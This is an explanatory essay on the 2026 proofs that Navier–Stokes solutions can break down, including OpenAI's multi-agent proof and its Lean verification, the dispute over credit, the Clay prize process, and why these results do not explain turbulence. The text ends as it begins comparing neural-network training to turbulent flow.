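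The core has to join the calmer fluid around it, but the momentum equation does not balance in the ring between them. An outside force could restore the balance, but it would have to become infinite. The construction instead fills the ring with small oscillating pulses. Their velocities average to zero around the ring, but the products of their velocity components do not, just as in Reynolds's stresses, so the pulses carry momentum across the ring. They are shaped so that this transport supplies the missing force.

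An exponentially small external force starts each pulse, and the vortex's shear then amplifies it. The shear also steadily shortens the pulse's waves until viscosity destroys the pulse. Finer and briefer pulses follow as the breakdown approaches. Further corrections remove the remaining imbalance, and the force that is left stays smooth. Beyond the ring, the fluid circles the axis and slows by friction, without any external force.

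### How the agents found it, and what the computer checked

OpenAI's researchers started on 1 September, with a model more capable than any the company had released. They gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. They also set easier problems, and on one of these, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that solutions of the Euler equations can break down with no force. *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, which gives the proof, also builds up waves in layers. It puts all the seeds in the starting velocity, so it needs no force later.

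The researchers then gave this result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved more agents over from other problems. They also used another AI tool, Codex, to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents. It reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and by then it had produced about 130 billion tokens of text. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

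GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released, took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. This establishes the theorem, provided that its statement in Lean means what mathematicians intend, but it doesn't establish every line of the written paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found differences between the paper and the Lean version. In one estimate, the paper assumes control of four extra rates of change where the Lean version needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean version reaches a different bound on the pressure by a different argument. They accept that the Lean code shows "that the theorem is correct" and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that people who want to learn from the written argument still have to check it.

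In November, mathematicians at Fudan University released *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), which keeps two of OpenAI's ideas and is still well over 100 pages long.

Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, asked how special the force has to be. They took an arbitrary smooth flow, stilled it in a tiny region and put a shrunken copy of OpenAI's vortex there. The scaling rule explains why this changes the force so little. In a copy λ times smaller, the force is λ³ times stronger, but it fills 1/λ³ of the volume for 1/λ² of the time. If one squares the force, adds it up over space, takes the square root and adds that up over time, the result is

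λ³ × λ^(−3/2) × λ^(−2) = λ^(−1/2)

times the original, which is as small as one likes for large λ. Measured this way, every smooth flow has a force arbitrarily close to its own that makes the fluid break down. It doesn't follow that a force chosen at random would do so. The result also depends on the measure. If one includes rates of change of the force as well, the shrunken copy no longer counts as a small change.

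### Breakdown with no force

OpenAI's theorem left statement A open because it does not cover a fluid with no force on it. Alpöge and Buckmaster settled that case on 20 November, again with heavy use of AI and with a Lean check. On the same day, they and Matei Coiculescu released a proof that solutions of the Euler equations can break down without a force. OpenAI had already proved this, but Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the new proof as human-readable.

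Tao says that, for Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Buckmaster followed one of the routes that experts expected to work. They first used a computer to build an approximate solution that is discretely self-similar. Such a flow changes shape as it shrinks, but after each cycle it is a smaller, faster copy of what it was a cycle earlier, much like the imagined flow that keeps halving in size. Because the shape may change within a cycle, the 1996 theorem doesn't rule out such a flow.

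The second step is to prove that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. A simple case is the equation x² = 2. The guess 1.4142 has a square of about 1.99996, which is 0.00004 too small. Near the guess, x² rises about 2.8 times as fast as x, so an exact solution must lie within 0.00002 of it. So one can prove that an exact solution exists without knowing it. For a fluid, the unknown is a whole velocity field, so the proof has to bound how much an error could grow in infinitely many directions, and strictly control rounding errors. Buckmaster had lectured on this kind of proof in July, according to an abstract that theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on the social network Mastodon.

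The November proof is therefore closer in method to Chen and Hou's work than to the layered constructions. Tao thinks its general strategy is clear but wants a properly written version.

### Credit and the prize

The people involved disagree about how OpenAI arrived at its proof. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI began working on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. He and Alpöge had also used OpenAI's tools in their work, and Quanta Magazine reads his statement as suggesting that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from it. OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, and later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before publication, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks it unlikely, but can't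 rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly, and recognises their priority for the Euler equations with a force. Outsiders can't check most of this. The debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman calls the heroes of the story, is less in doubt.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (11 September 2026), it wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its process was "deliberately unhurried". In its latest statement, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute acknowledges that it wrote the rules when computers and formal proof checking were far less developed, but it stands by their principles: correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

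Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* explains that a solution must appear in a refereed journal or something similar and then win general acceptance over at least two years. No award is therefore likely before late 2028. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money. The rules also allow the institute to include other researchers in an award if the solution depends crucially on their earlier published ideas, which could benefit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

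## Does the proof of breakdown explain turbulence?

The proofs of 2026 do not explain turbulence. They show that certain carefully built flows reach infinite speed. A theory of turbulence has to derive the averages that almost all strongly stirred flows share, and nobody has shown that breakdown happens in ordinary turbulence or that it affects those averages. Onsager's 1949 conjecture about how rough a flow must be to lose energy without friction is much more relevant to turbulence.

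### What would connect the two

Leray suspected in 1934 that breakdown and turbulence were connected, and he called his weak solutions "turbulent solutions". For breakdown to explain turbulence, ordinary turbulent flows would have to break down, or nearly do so, often enough to matter. Someone would then have to use these events to calculate a measured quantity, such as the dissipation rate or the exponents ζ_p.

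OpenAI's vortex has little effect on the dissipation. With a time τ left before breakdown, and ignoring a small correction to the exponents, its core has a width proportional to τ^(1/2) and a speed proportional to τ^(−1/2). The velocity gradients are then proportional to τ^(−1). Squaring them and multiplying by the volume gives

dissipation in the core ∝ τ^(−2) × τ^(3/2) = τ^(−1/2)

This rate becomes infinite, but its total over the remaining time is proportional to τ^(1/2), which shrinks to zero. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* also finds that the total dissipation is finite.

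Lowering the viscosity doesn't bring the vortex closer to turbulence. The dissipation anomaly concerns flows whose size and speed stay the same while the viscosity ν falls. OpenAI's solution for each ν is the flow at viscosity 1 with both its size and its speed multiplied by √ν. The Reynolds number is therefore the same for every ν, and the total energy lost to friction is proportional to ν^(5/2).

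The force is also very unusual. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) proves that a flow like OpenAI's stays smooth if the force is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Uniform gravity and zero force are both analytic. An analytic force makes the velocity analytic too, and the values of an analytic function in one small region determine it everywhere else. The core of OpenAI's vortex is perfectly symmetric about its axis, so under an analytic force the surrounding flow would have to be symmetric as well. That would rule out the uneven pulses that hold the vortex together. The theorem applies only to flows with a symmetric core and growth rates like those of OpenAI's vortex, so it doesn't rule out breakdown without a force, which Alpöge and Buckmaster proved two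 months later by another method.

The density result of Cao and colleagues doesn't make such forces typical. Fractions, for example, lie arbitrarily close to every number on a line, but a number picked at random has zero probability of being a fraction.

Researchers have come closer to a connection in shell models and similar simplifications. *Cascade mechanisms for Navier-Stokes blow-up* (Cheskidov, Dai and Palasek, 2026) studies a model of this kind by Obukhov, in which one parameter sets how intermittent the flow is. Energy rising from infinitely small scales can make the solution singular at the first instant, and the same starting state then has more than one solution. If intermittency is high, this can happen even when the energy is finite. In a related model, an ordinary cascade towards small scales, with no force, leads to a breakdown that resembles OpenAI's. *Finite-time blowup in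 the inviscid GOY and Sabra models* (2026) deals with breakdown in two models that turbulence researchers often use. All these models leave out the shapes of eddies, so they can't show whether real eddies behave this way.

### What researchers made of the result

Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company that specialises in turbulence, described the proof's effect on engineering as "not much", according to Kovac in *What does OpenAI's blockbuster mathematics proof mean for the real world?* Beroz added that a new aircraft can take ten years and $30 billion to develop, with about half of both going on physical tests because the software is poor. The software's weak points are closures and coarse grids, and a proof about infinite speed doesn't improve either. OpenAI's theorem also doesn't concern flow along walls, as *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out,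 and walls are central to the turbulence around aircraft and in pipes.

A real fluid would stop obeying the equations long before its speed became infinite. If a vortex in water shrank while its speed times its radius stayed roughly equal to the viscosity (10⁻⁶ m²/s), it would reach the speed of sound (1,500 m/s) at a radius of about 0.7 nanometres, when it was only a few molecules across. A vortex with a larger product of speed and radius would reach that speed at a larger radius. In either case, water would no longer behave as an incompressible, continuous substance.

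Florian Schaefer of New York University told Kovac that the equations have "a certain regime of validity", but that their breakdown might help researchers understand where they are incomplete. Physicists already knew of some limits, such as the thermal noise that starts to matter near the Kolmogorov length. They have now learned that the equations can take a fluid from smooth, moderate motion to a state where the equations' assumptions fail. The equations don't indicate what should replace them in that state.

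The proof concerns a single vortex that nobody has seen in a turbulent flow, so Quanta Magazine's conclusion that "Turbulence is even weirder than it appears to be" seems to fit the equations better than it fits turbulence. Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* that solving such problems is only a proxy for gaining mathematical insight, and that without insight, solving even this problem matters much less to mathematics than popular media sometimes suggest.

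Some mathematicians thought OpenAI had answered the less interesting question. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said in September that "the most important problem is unsolved," according to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* He meant the case with no force, which Alpöge and Buckmaster have since settled. In his note on their November proof, Tao discusses how well mathematicians understand it so far and doesn't mention turbulence. Removing the force makes the result more natural, but it is still about a special starting flow that nobody has linked to turbulent averages.

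### Onsager's conjecture

Onsager attributed the dissipation anomaly to the roughness of the velocity and proposed how rough it must be. Suppose the velocity difference across any distance r is never more than a constant times r^h. A smooth flow has h = 1, and a smaller h allows a rougher one. Onsager conjectured that solutions of the Euler equations conserve energy if h is greater than 1/3 but may lose it if h is smaller.

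Peter Constantin, Weinan E and Edriss Titi proved the first half in 1994. The idea is to average the velocity over balls of radius ℓ, as in large-eddy simulation. The averaged flow passes energy to smaller eddies at a rate given by the leftover stress times the velocity gradient. The stress is at most about the square of the velocity difference across ℓ, or ℓ^(2h), and the gradient is at most about ℓ^h/ℓ. So

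energy passed to eddies smaller than ℓ ≤ constant × ℓ^(2h) × ℓ^(h−1) = constant × ℓ^(3h−1)

If h is greater than 1/3, this falls to zero as ℓ shrinks, and no energy can escape through ever smaller eddies.

Philip Isett completed the second half in 2018. According to *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown*, notes from a lecture by the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano, Isett constructed a solution for every h below 1/3 in which the fluid starts at rest, moves for a limited time without any outside force, and comes to rest again. No real fluid gains energy like this, but Buckmaster and three colleagues soon built solutions whose energy changes over time in any chosen way, including a steady decline.

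The threshold is also Kolmogorov's exponent. In the 1941 theory, the velocity difference across a distance r is about (εr)^(1/3), which is just rough enough to keep energy moving to smaller scales at a constant rate. Onsager's theorem therefore explains why a flow that loses energy without viscosity can't be smoother than this, but not why turbulence is this rough. Explaining that would require a proof that ordinary Navier–Stokes flows approach an Euler solution of the right kind as the viscosity falls. The singularities of 2026 don't help much, because OpenAI's flow is rough at only one point and one moment, while turbulence dissipates energy in many places all the time.

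### One start, several futures

Isett's solutions also show that a rough flow can have more than one future, because the fluid that starts moving from rest could also have stayed at rest. The solutions come from convex integration, a method that Camillo De Lellis and László Székelyhidi brought into fluid dynamics from geometry. It roughly reverses Reynolds's averaging. It starts with a smooth flow that satisfies the equations except for a leftover stress, and adds fine waves whose products, on average, cancel most of that stress. Finer waves then cancel most of what remains, and so on without end. Different choices of waves lead to different solutions. Tao described the layered method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as "somewhat in the spirit of" convex integration.

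In 2019 Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol extended the method to the Navier–Stokes equations. For any smooth function e(t) that is never negative, they proved that some weak solution in a periodic box satisfies

∫|u|² dx = e(t)

at every moment. If e(t) is zero, then positive, then zero again, still water bursts into motion and stops, with friction but no outside force.

Such solutions violate Leray's energy law, which says that the energy of an unforced fluid can only fall. Weak solutions that obey it are called Leray–Hopf solutions, and they are much harder to multiply. In 2022 Dallas Albritton, Elia Brué and Maria Colombo found two that start from rest under the same force. However, OpenAI notes that this force is singular at the starting time. Hou (2026) described a proof with Yixuan Wang and Changhe Yang that needs no force. It uses a computer to find a flow that spreads out while keeping its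 shape U, and shows that this shape is unstable to some disturbance V. Near the start, the second solution is roughly

u = t^(−1/2)[U(x/√t) + t^a V(x/√t)]

with a greater than zero. As t goes back to zero, the V term vanishes compared with the U term. Both solutions therefore have exactly the same start, and then they separate.

The starting velocity in this kind of flow grows as 1 over the distance to one point, where it is infinite. If a flow starts smooth, no other Leray–Hopf solution with the same starting velocity can differ from it while it stays smooth. A second solution can therefore appear only after a breakdown, which connects non-uniqueness to the November proof. At the moment of breakdown, a flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales also has a velocity that grows roughly as 1 over the distance to one point. Such a flow could plausibly continue in several ways, but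 a proof of breakdown doesn't establish that it can.

If one state has several futures, the equations alone don't determine what happens next. We need either another rule to select a future or a theory that gives only probabilities. *Interpreting convex integration results in hydrodynamics* (Eyink, Gimperlein and colleagues, 2025) collects several experts' views on whether Buckmaster and Vicol's theorem matters for real fluids. Simon Markfelder wrote that selection rules, such as choosing the solution that loses energy fastest, had not yet worked for the Euler equations. Mikhail Osipov thought the equations don't apply to any solution that varies strongly on ever smaller scales. He gave the example of a defect in a liquid crystal, which is a single point in the continuum equations but has a real core of finite size.

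Eyink and Goldenfeld argued that non-uniqueness matters for turbulence when it occurs in the Euler equations, but not when it occurs in the Navier–Stokes equations. With thermal noise and a smallest length added, the Navier–Stokes equations have exactly one solution for each history of the noise. The Euler equations plausibly describe the inertial range at very high Reynolds numbers, and mathematicians have proved that they can have many solutions from the same starting flow, even when energy is not allowed to increase. Eyink and a colleague proved that spontaneous stochasticity, in which vanishingly small noise still leads to different outcomes, requires this kind of non-uniqueness, but nobody has proved that turbulent flows are spontaneously stochastic.

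### Which averages have proofs

Mathematicians have proved a few things about turbulent averages directly, mostly without needing to know whether solutions break down.

| Quantity | Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|---|
| Dissipation rate | An upper limit; for specially designed forces, also a lower limit above zero as viscosity vanishes | A lower limit for ordinary turbulence |
| 4/5 law | Holds under stated conditions | That ordinary turbulence meets them |
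| Long-run averages | Unique for randomly stirred flow in two dimensions | The same in three dimensions |
| Fine-scale spectrum of a stirred scalar | Batchelor's k^(−1) law, in some randomly stirred flows | The same for the full three-dimensional equations |
| The −5/3 spectrum and the exponents ζ_p other than ζ₃ | No derivation from the equations | Their values |
| Logarithmic law near a wall | No derivation from the equations | Its form and the constant κ |

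Charles Doering and Ciprian Foias published an upper limit on dissipation in 2002. Suppose a steady force of strength F, varying over a length ℓ, stirs a fluid to a typical speed U. The force can't supply energy faster than about FU, so ε is at most about FU. On average, the transport and viscous terms must balance the force, which means F is at most about U²/ℓ + νU/ℓ². Together these give

ε ≤ c₁U³/ℓ + c₂νU²/ℓ²

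where c₁ and c₂ depend only on the shape of the force. Dividing by U³/ℓ shows that the dimensionless rate D is at most c₁ + c₂/Re. The argument works for Leray–Hopf solutions, so it still holds if the flow breaks down.

A lower limit is much harder to prove. Laminar flow under the same force also solves the equations, even when it is unstable, and its D falls as 1/Re. So no constant positive lower limit can hold for every solution. To prove the dissipation anomaly, one would have to exclude such exceptional flows and show how typical ones behave.

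Batchelor's law concerns a dye that spreads by diffusion much more slowly than momentum does. Below the Kolmogorov length the velocity is smooth, so it stretches patches of dye into thinner and thinner strips at a roughly steady rate s, and their wavenumber grows as dk/dt = sk. If variations in the dye pass to smaller scales at a constant rate χ, their spectrum is

E(k) = χ/(sk)

George Batchelor predicted this in 1959. About sixty years later, Jacob Bedrossian, Alex Blumenthal and Sam Punshon-Smith proved a version of it for randomly stirred flows in two dimensions, or in three with a stronger form of viscosity. The dye obeys a linear equation and the velocity is smooth at these scales. In the inertial range the velocity is rough and carries itself along, so the proof doesn't work there.

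## Why has turbulence resisted explanation for so long?

"The turbulence problem" is a collection of puzzles, and people keep using the name for those that remain unsolved. Researchers solved one in two years and others in about a century. The main ones still open require deriving averages from the equations. Physicists found a way to do this in the 1970s for magnets and fluids at their critical points, but have not done so for turbulence.

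*A Kind of Boundary-Layer 'Flutter'* (Eckert, 2017), a history of one of these puzzles, calls turbulence a "bundle of problems". The table lists seven of them separately, with the most commonly used dates.

| Puzzle | Noticed | Explained | Years | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does a fluid with very little friction resist a moving body? (d'Alembert's paradox) | 1752 | 1904 | 152 | New approximation to the known equations |
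| At what Reynolds number can a pipe sustain turbulence? | 1883 | 2011 | 128 | Measurement and statistics of puffs |
| How can one close the averaged equations? | 1895 | Open | 131 so far | Models with fitted constants |
| Why does the drag on a ball suddenly fall as it goes faster? (the drag crisis) | 1912 | 1914 | 2 | The idea of 1904, tested by experiment |
| Does smooth flow along a flat plate become unstable? | About 1916 | 1929, confirmed in the early 1940s | 13 to about 25 | Calculation, then a better wind tunnel |
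| Can smooth solutions break down? | 1934 | 2026 | 92 | Proof |
| Why is small-scale motion intermittent, and what are its exponents? | 1949 | Open | 77 so far | Formulas based on guesses about the flow |

### D'Alembert's paradox

Air pushes back on a hand held out of a moving car's window, but according to the theory of frictionless fluids, a body moving through a fluid at a steady speed meets no resistance. Pushing a body at speed U against a drag F takes a power of FU. Without friction, none of this energy becomes heat. The flow pattern travels with the body unchanged, so the fluid's kinetic energy doesn't grow either. FU must therefore be zero, and so must F.

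Mathematicians were slow to accept that their theory led to this result, as Grimberg, Pauls and Frisch (2008) recount in *Genesis of d'Alembert's paradox and analytical elaboration of the drag problem*. In 1745 Euler calculated the force on a thin stream of fluid bending round a body, and found that it is zero if the stream regains its original speed and direction behind the body. He rejected this for air and water, and stopped the calculation partway round the body. In a treatise written in 1749 and published in 1752, Jean le Rond d'Alembert noticed that the pressures on the front and back of a symmetrical body should cancel, but he avoided the problem by assuming that the flow was not symmetrical. In 1766 Jean-Charles Borda found the energy argument and took it as proof that one should not apply conservation of energy to this problem. D'Alembert finally presented the result in 1768 as "a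 singular paradox which I leave to future Geometers to elucidate".

In 1846 Saint-Venant proved the result for bodies of any shape and attributed it to the missing friction. It was harder to explain how friction could cause so much drag. A ball 20 centimetres wide, moving through air at 10 metres per second, has a Reynolds number of about 130,000, so friction should be negligible compared with inertia.

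In 1901 Ludwig Prandtl was working in a machine factory, where a system for sucking up wood shavings used too much power because the air separated from the walls of its widening tubes. He fixed it with a better design but kept wondering why the air separated. In a ten-minute talk at Heidelberg in 1904, he explained the separation using the boundary layer, a very thin layer of fluid next to a surface. Fluid touching the surface sticks to it, and the speed rises from zero to nearly its full value across the layer. Friction matters there however small the viscosity is, because the layer gets thinner as the viscosity falls.

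A simple equation shows why one can't just drop the friction. Let u be the speed as a fraction of its full value, y the distance from the wall, and a a small number that stands for viscosity:

a du/dy = 1 − u, with u = 0 at the wall

Setting a to zero gives u = 1 everywhere, which is wrong at the wall. The true solution is u = 1 − e^(−y/a). Its slope at the wall is 1/a, so the friction term a du/dy equals 1 there for every value of a. In a real fluid, the layer has a thickness δ at which friction and inertia are about equal:

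νU/δ² ≈ U²/L, so δ ≈ L/√Re

For the ball this is about half a millimetre.

A layer this thin can change the whole flow. Air speeds up around the front of the ball and slows down behind its widest part, where the pressure rises. The air outside the layer has enough energy to move into the higher pressure, but the air inside has lost too much to friction. This slowed air stops and turns back, and the main stream leaves the surface. The result is a broad wake at low pressure, which no longer balances the high pressure on the front. Prandtl (1904), in *Motion of Fluids with Very Little Viscosity*, tested this in a water tank, using shiny flakes of iron ore to show the motion. When he sucked a little water through a slot in a cylinder, the flow stayed attached to the surface as far as the slot.

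The idea also made calculation much easier. Normally one has to solve for the whole flow at once because of the pressure. In a thin boundary layer, the flow outside sets the pressure, so one can start at the front of the body and work downstream step by step. Physics Today (2005) describes this as the main mathematical breakthrough. But few people outside Göttingen noticed the theory at first. The 1924 edition of Horace Lamb's standard textbook gave the boundary layer one paragraph, and aircraft designers did not begin to use the theory until the late 1920s.

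A few researchers still propose other explanations. *Resolution of d'Alembert's paradox using slip boundary conditions* (2022) reports simulations in which the fluid slides along the surface with friction instead of sticking to it. The simulated drag is realistic once the friction is strong enough. But very strong friction of this kind amounts to sticking, so the result doesn't really count against Prandtl's explanation.

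### The drag crisis

In 1912 Prandtl's group measured the drag on spheres and got very different results from Gustave Eiffel, the builder of the tower, who had a wind tunnel in Paris. According to Eckert (2017), in *Ludwig Prandtl and the growth of fluid mechanics in Germany*, the group suspected Eiffel of leaving out a factor of 2. Eiffel repeated his measurements and found that both sets of results were right. The air in his tunnel moved faster, and above a critical speed the drag coefficient (the drag divided by the frontal area and by half the air density times the speed squared) suddenly fell.

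A smooth sphere's drag coefficient falls from about 0.5 to 0.2 at a Reynolds number of around 300,000. The 20-centimetre ball reaches this number at about 22 metres per second, where its drag falls from nearly 5 newtons to about 2.

Prandtl's group narrowed their tunnel with a nozzle to raise the air speed, and saw the same drop. Prandtl then found that the drop occurs because the boundary layer becomes turbulent. Turbulence mixes fast air from outside into the layer, which gives the air near the surface enough energy to follow the sphere further round before it separates. This narrows the wake, which reduces the drag by more than the extra friction adds. In 1914 he put a thin wire around a sphere to make the layer turbulent at a lower speed. Smoke showed that the wake shrank, although one would expect a wire to increase the drag.

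He could do this in two years because he already had the concept of the boundary layer and his explanation predicted something he could test with a piece of wire. He did not need to know why the layer becomes turbulent or to calculate the turbulence inside it.

### Four reasons for the difficulty

Physicists often solve a hard equation by starting from an easier one and adding small corrections. The series 1 − x + x² − x³ + … quickly approaches 1/(1 + x) if x is 0.1, but if x is 10, each term is larger than the last. The Navier–Stokes equations are easy to solve without the transport term, but the corrections for that term grow with the Reynolds number. Physicists can instead start from zero viscosity and treat 1/Re as the small number, but that means starting from the Euler equations, which nobody can solve for a turbulent flow. A small parameter does help, and physicists calculated the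 exponents for a dye in Kraichnan's artificial random flow by making one parameter small. But Goldenfeld and Shih (2016), in *Turbulence as a problem in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, point out that the critical point didn't seem to have a small parameter either, and physicists solved that problem anyway.

Eddies also interact strongly with others of similar size, so there is no gap in size between the motion one wants to average away and the motion one wants to keep. A gas has such a gap, so a single number, the viscosity, can represent the effect of its molecules. *What is isotropic turbulence and why is it important?* cites Sreenivasan's comparison with atoms: physicists can solve an atom with one electron exactly, but need approximations for several interacting electrons. Shell models contain little except interactions between neighbouring eddy sizes, yet researchers have calculated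 their intermittent exponents only in special cases, which suggests that these interactions are a serious obstacle by themselves. However, there is no such gap at a critical point either.

Pressure makes turbulence harder to explain because it links every part of the fluid to every other. Two simpler cases support this view. Prandtl's boundary-layer equations were easier mainly because the pressure came from outside the layer, and the Burgers equation, which has no pressure, has exponents that follow directly from its shocks. But pressure can't be the whole explanation. It acts just as widely in two dimensions, where solutions stay smooth, and intermittency also appears in shell models and in Kraichnan's dye problem, which have no pressure.

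Poor equipment delayed some answers. In 1929 Prandtl's student Walter Tollmien calculated that certain waves should grow in the boundary layer along a flat plate. Experiments in a six-metre water channel in Göttingen found no clear evidence of them, and at the end of the 1930s G. I. Taylor concluded that "the experimental evidence is against the instability theory". But the air in existing wind tunnels was so disturbed that it made the layer turbulent before anyone could see the waves. During the Second World War, researchers at the US National Bureau of Standards used a much steadier tunnel and found the waves, which they had not expected. Cost was also an obstacle. According to Eckert, the American aeronautics agency NACA officially called its low-turbulence tunnel an "icing tunnel" because boundary-layer research sounded too academic to justify the expense.

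The need for long, precise tubes and patient counting also delayed progress on the pipe problem. Intermittency is different, because no one has derived the exponents even with complete data from simulations.

### Why the renormalization group worked for magnets

Near the temperature at which iron loses its magnetism, patches of aligned atoms form at every size up to a maximum, ξ, which grows without limit as the iron approaches that temperature. Goldenfeld and Shih describe three steps toward calculating how fast ξ grows. Benjamin Widom found that measurements at different temperatures and magnetic fields fall on a single curve when rescaled properly. In 1966 Leo Kadanoff explained this by grouping atoms into blocks and treating each block as one large atom. In 1971 Kenneth Wilson worked out how the forces between blocks change as the blocks grow.

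At the critical point, the forces settle into a form that no longer changes. Let s be the relative distance from the critical temperature. Blocks b atoms wide make every length b times shorter when measured in blocks, and they behave like atoms at a distance b^y s from the critical temperature. So

ξ(s) = b ξ(b^y s)

Choosing b so that b^y s = 1 gives ξ ∝ s^(−1/y). Wilson's method provides y. Wilson and Michael Fisher also found a small parameter, 4 − d, where d is the number of dimensions. Above four dimensions a simple theory gives the right exponent, 1/y = 1/2, so they calculated corrections in powers of 4 − d. In three dimensions this parameter equals 1, which isn't small, but for the simplest magnets the first correction brings the exponent to 0.58 and the second brings it to 0.63, the accepted value.

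Nelkin pointed out the resemblance to turbulence in 1974, but turbulence lacks several features that magnets have. For a magnet in equilibrium, a known formula gives the probability of each arrangement of its atoms from only the energy and the temperature. Turbulence constantly gains and loses energy, and nobody has an equivalent formula for it. *Renormalization group in the infinite-dimensional turbulence* (2008) adds that there is no number of dimensions above which the simple theory becomes exact, so 4 − d has no counterpart in turbulence. Physicists instead use a parameter that describes how the stirring is spread over eddy sizes, and its realistic value isn't small. A simple magnet also has only two independent exponents, while turbulence seems to need a new one for every power p.

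Another difference is that Wilson averaged over small scales because atomic details stop mattering at large ones, whereas in turbulence the details of the stirring are supposed to stop mattering at small scales. *Turbulence under a magnifying glass* therefore suggests an inverse method that removes large scales first, but asks whether the whole analogy might be too naive.

Goldenfeld and Shih think that physicists skipped a step by trying to copy Wilson before they had anything like Widom's curve. They found a candidate in measurements that Johann Nikuradse made in Prandtl's laboratory in the 1930s, using pipes of width D roughened with grains of size r. If f is the friction factor, the pressure drop in suitable units, they expected

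f = Re^(−1/4) F((r/D) Re^(3/4))

where F is the same function for every pipe. In smooth pipes F is constant, which gives Blasius's law. In rough pipes at high Reynolds numbers, F grows as the cube root of its argument, so the Reynolds number cancels and f depends only on the roughness.

Nikuradse's data fall close to a single curve. They fit best with a small correction for intermittency, which adds 0.02 to Kolmogorov's exponent of 2/3. Measurements in the Göttingen wind tunnel gave a similar correction of about 0.03, so Nikuradse's pressure readings had in effect shown intermittency before Kolmogorov published his theory. But the correction is fitted to data, and nobody has done the equivalent of Wilson's calculation. Nobody has repeated Nikuradse's experiment either, so the evidence comes from one set of pipes.

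### How people have judged the progress

Theodore von Kármán recalled that Sommerfeld hoped to understand quantum mechanics and turbulence before he died. Kármán thought Sommerfeld had come somewhat nearer to understanding quantum mechanics but no closer to understanding turbulence.

In 1978 the mathematician Philip Saffman suggested that there might be no such thing as turbulence in general, only particular turbulent flows. The evidence is mixed. Small eddies in jets, pipes and tidal channels have nearly the same spectrum, but the exponents for high powers may depend on how the flow is produced. In *The rise and fall of ideas in turbulence*, Liepmann (1979) thought that the theory of homogeneous turbulence, which has the same statistics everywhere, had not led to decisive progress on mixing or on flows with a varying mean speed. His criticism still has some force, because nobody has derived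 the logarithmic law near a wall from such a theory.

John Lumley and Akiva Yaglom, who had spent their careers on the subject, concluded in 2001 that after a hundred years "turbulence studies are still in their infancy". They complained that the field had few great hypotheses and most experiments were exploratory. According to *What is isotropic turbulence and why is it important?*, this view is still largely justified, but the subject looks less chaotic if one concentrates on isotropic turbulence.

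Eckert (2019), in *The Turbulence Problem*, also describes a century of high hopes and repeated frustration. But in his history of the flat plate, he warns against picturing turbulence research as a long quest to solve the last riddle of classical physics. Much of the work came from people who wanted better airships, wings and wind tunnels. He could not attribute the delays to any single cause, even for the flat plate.

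### Why the delays are hard to count

Eckert finds no landmarks for turbulence like those in the fairly clear history of quantum mechanics from 1900 to the mid-1920s. D'Alembert's paradox took 78 years to explain, counting from his statement of it in 1768 to Saint-Venant's diagnosis in 1846, or more than 180, counting from Euler's calculation in 1745 to when aircraft designers began to use Prandtl's theory. For most of the eighteenth century, nobody had equations that included friction. After Navier found the right equations in 1822, it took another 82 years to reach Prandtl's theory in 1904.

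The dates also depend on what one accepts as an explanation. The pipe problem was solved in 2011 if a reliable critical Reynolds number and a statistical account are enough, but it remains open if an explanation requires deriving that number from the equations. By the stricter standard, Kolmogorov's −5/3 spectrum is also still unexplained, although many physicists would say he explained it in 1941.

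Turbulence is also a biased example, because people choose it for being famously unsolved. After Prandtl explained drag, it became part of ordinary aerodynamics, and few people now mention the drag crisis when they describe how hard turbulence is. The problems people still call turbulence are mostly those that nobody could solve quickly. They show that a process can resist explanation for a century after people learn its equations, but not how often this happens.

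## Is training a neural network like a turbulent flow?

Training a neural network is like a turbulent flow in some ways. In both, the governing rule is short and fully known, averaging it leaves terms that the averages alone don't determine, and the results follow power laws whose exponents researchers can measure but generally can't derive. However, researchers can widen or redesign a network until its equations become manageable, and they can't do the same with water. What a network learns also depends on its data, which no equation describes, and turbulence researchers mostly don't face this difficulty.

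### What is known about training

A neural network is a formula f(x; θ) that turns an input x, such as an image, into an output. It contains adjustable numbers called weights, θ, of which the largest networks have hundreds of billions. A loss function L(θ) measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, on average over the training examples. Training by gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats one step many times:

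new θ = θ − γ∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, to reduce the loss. The learning rate γ sets the size of the step. People usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples and often adjust the step for each weight, but the update rules for these variants are just as explicit.

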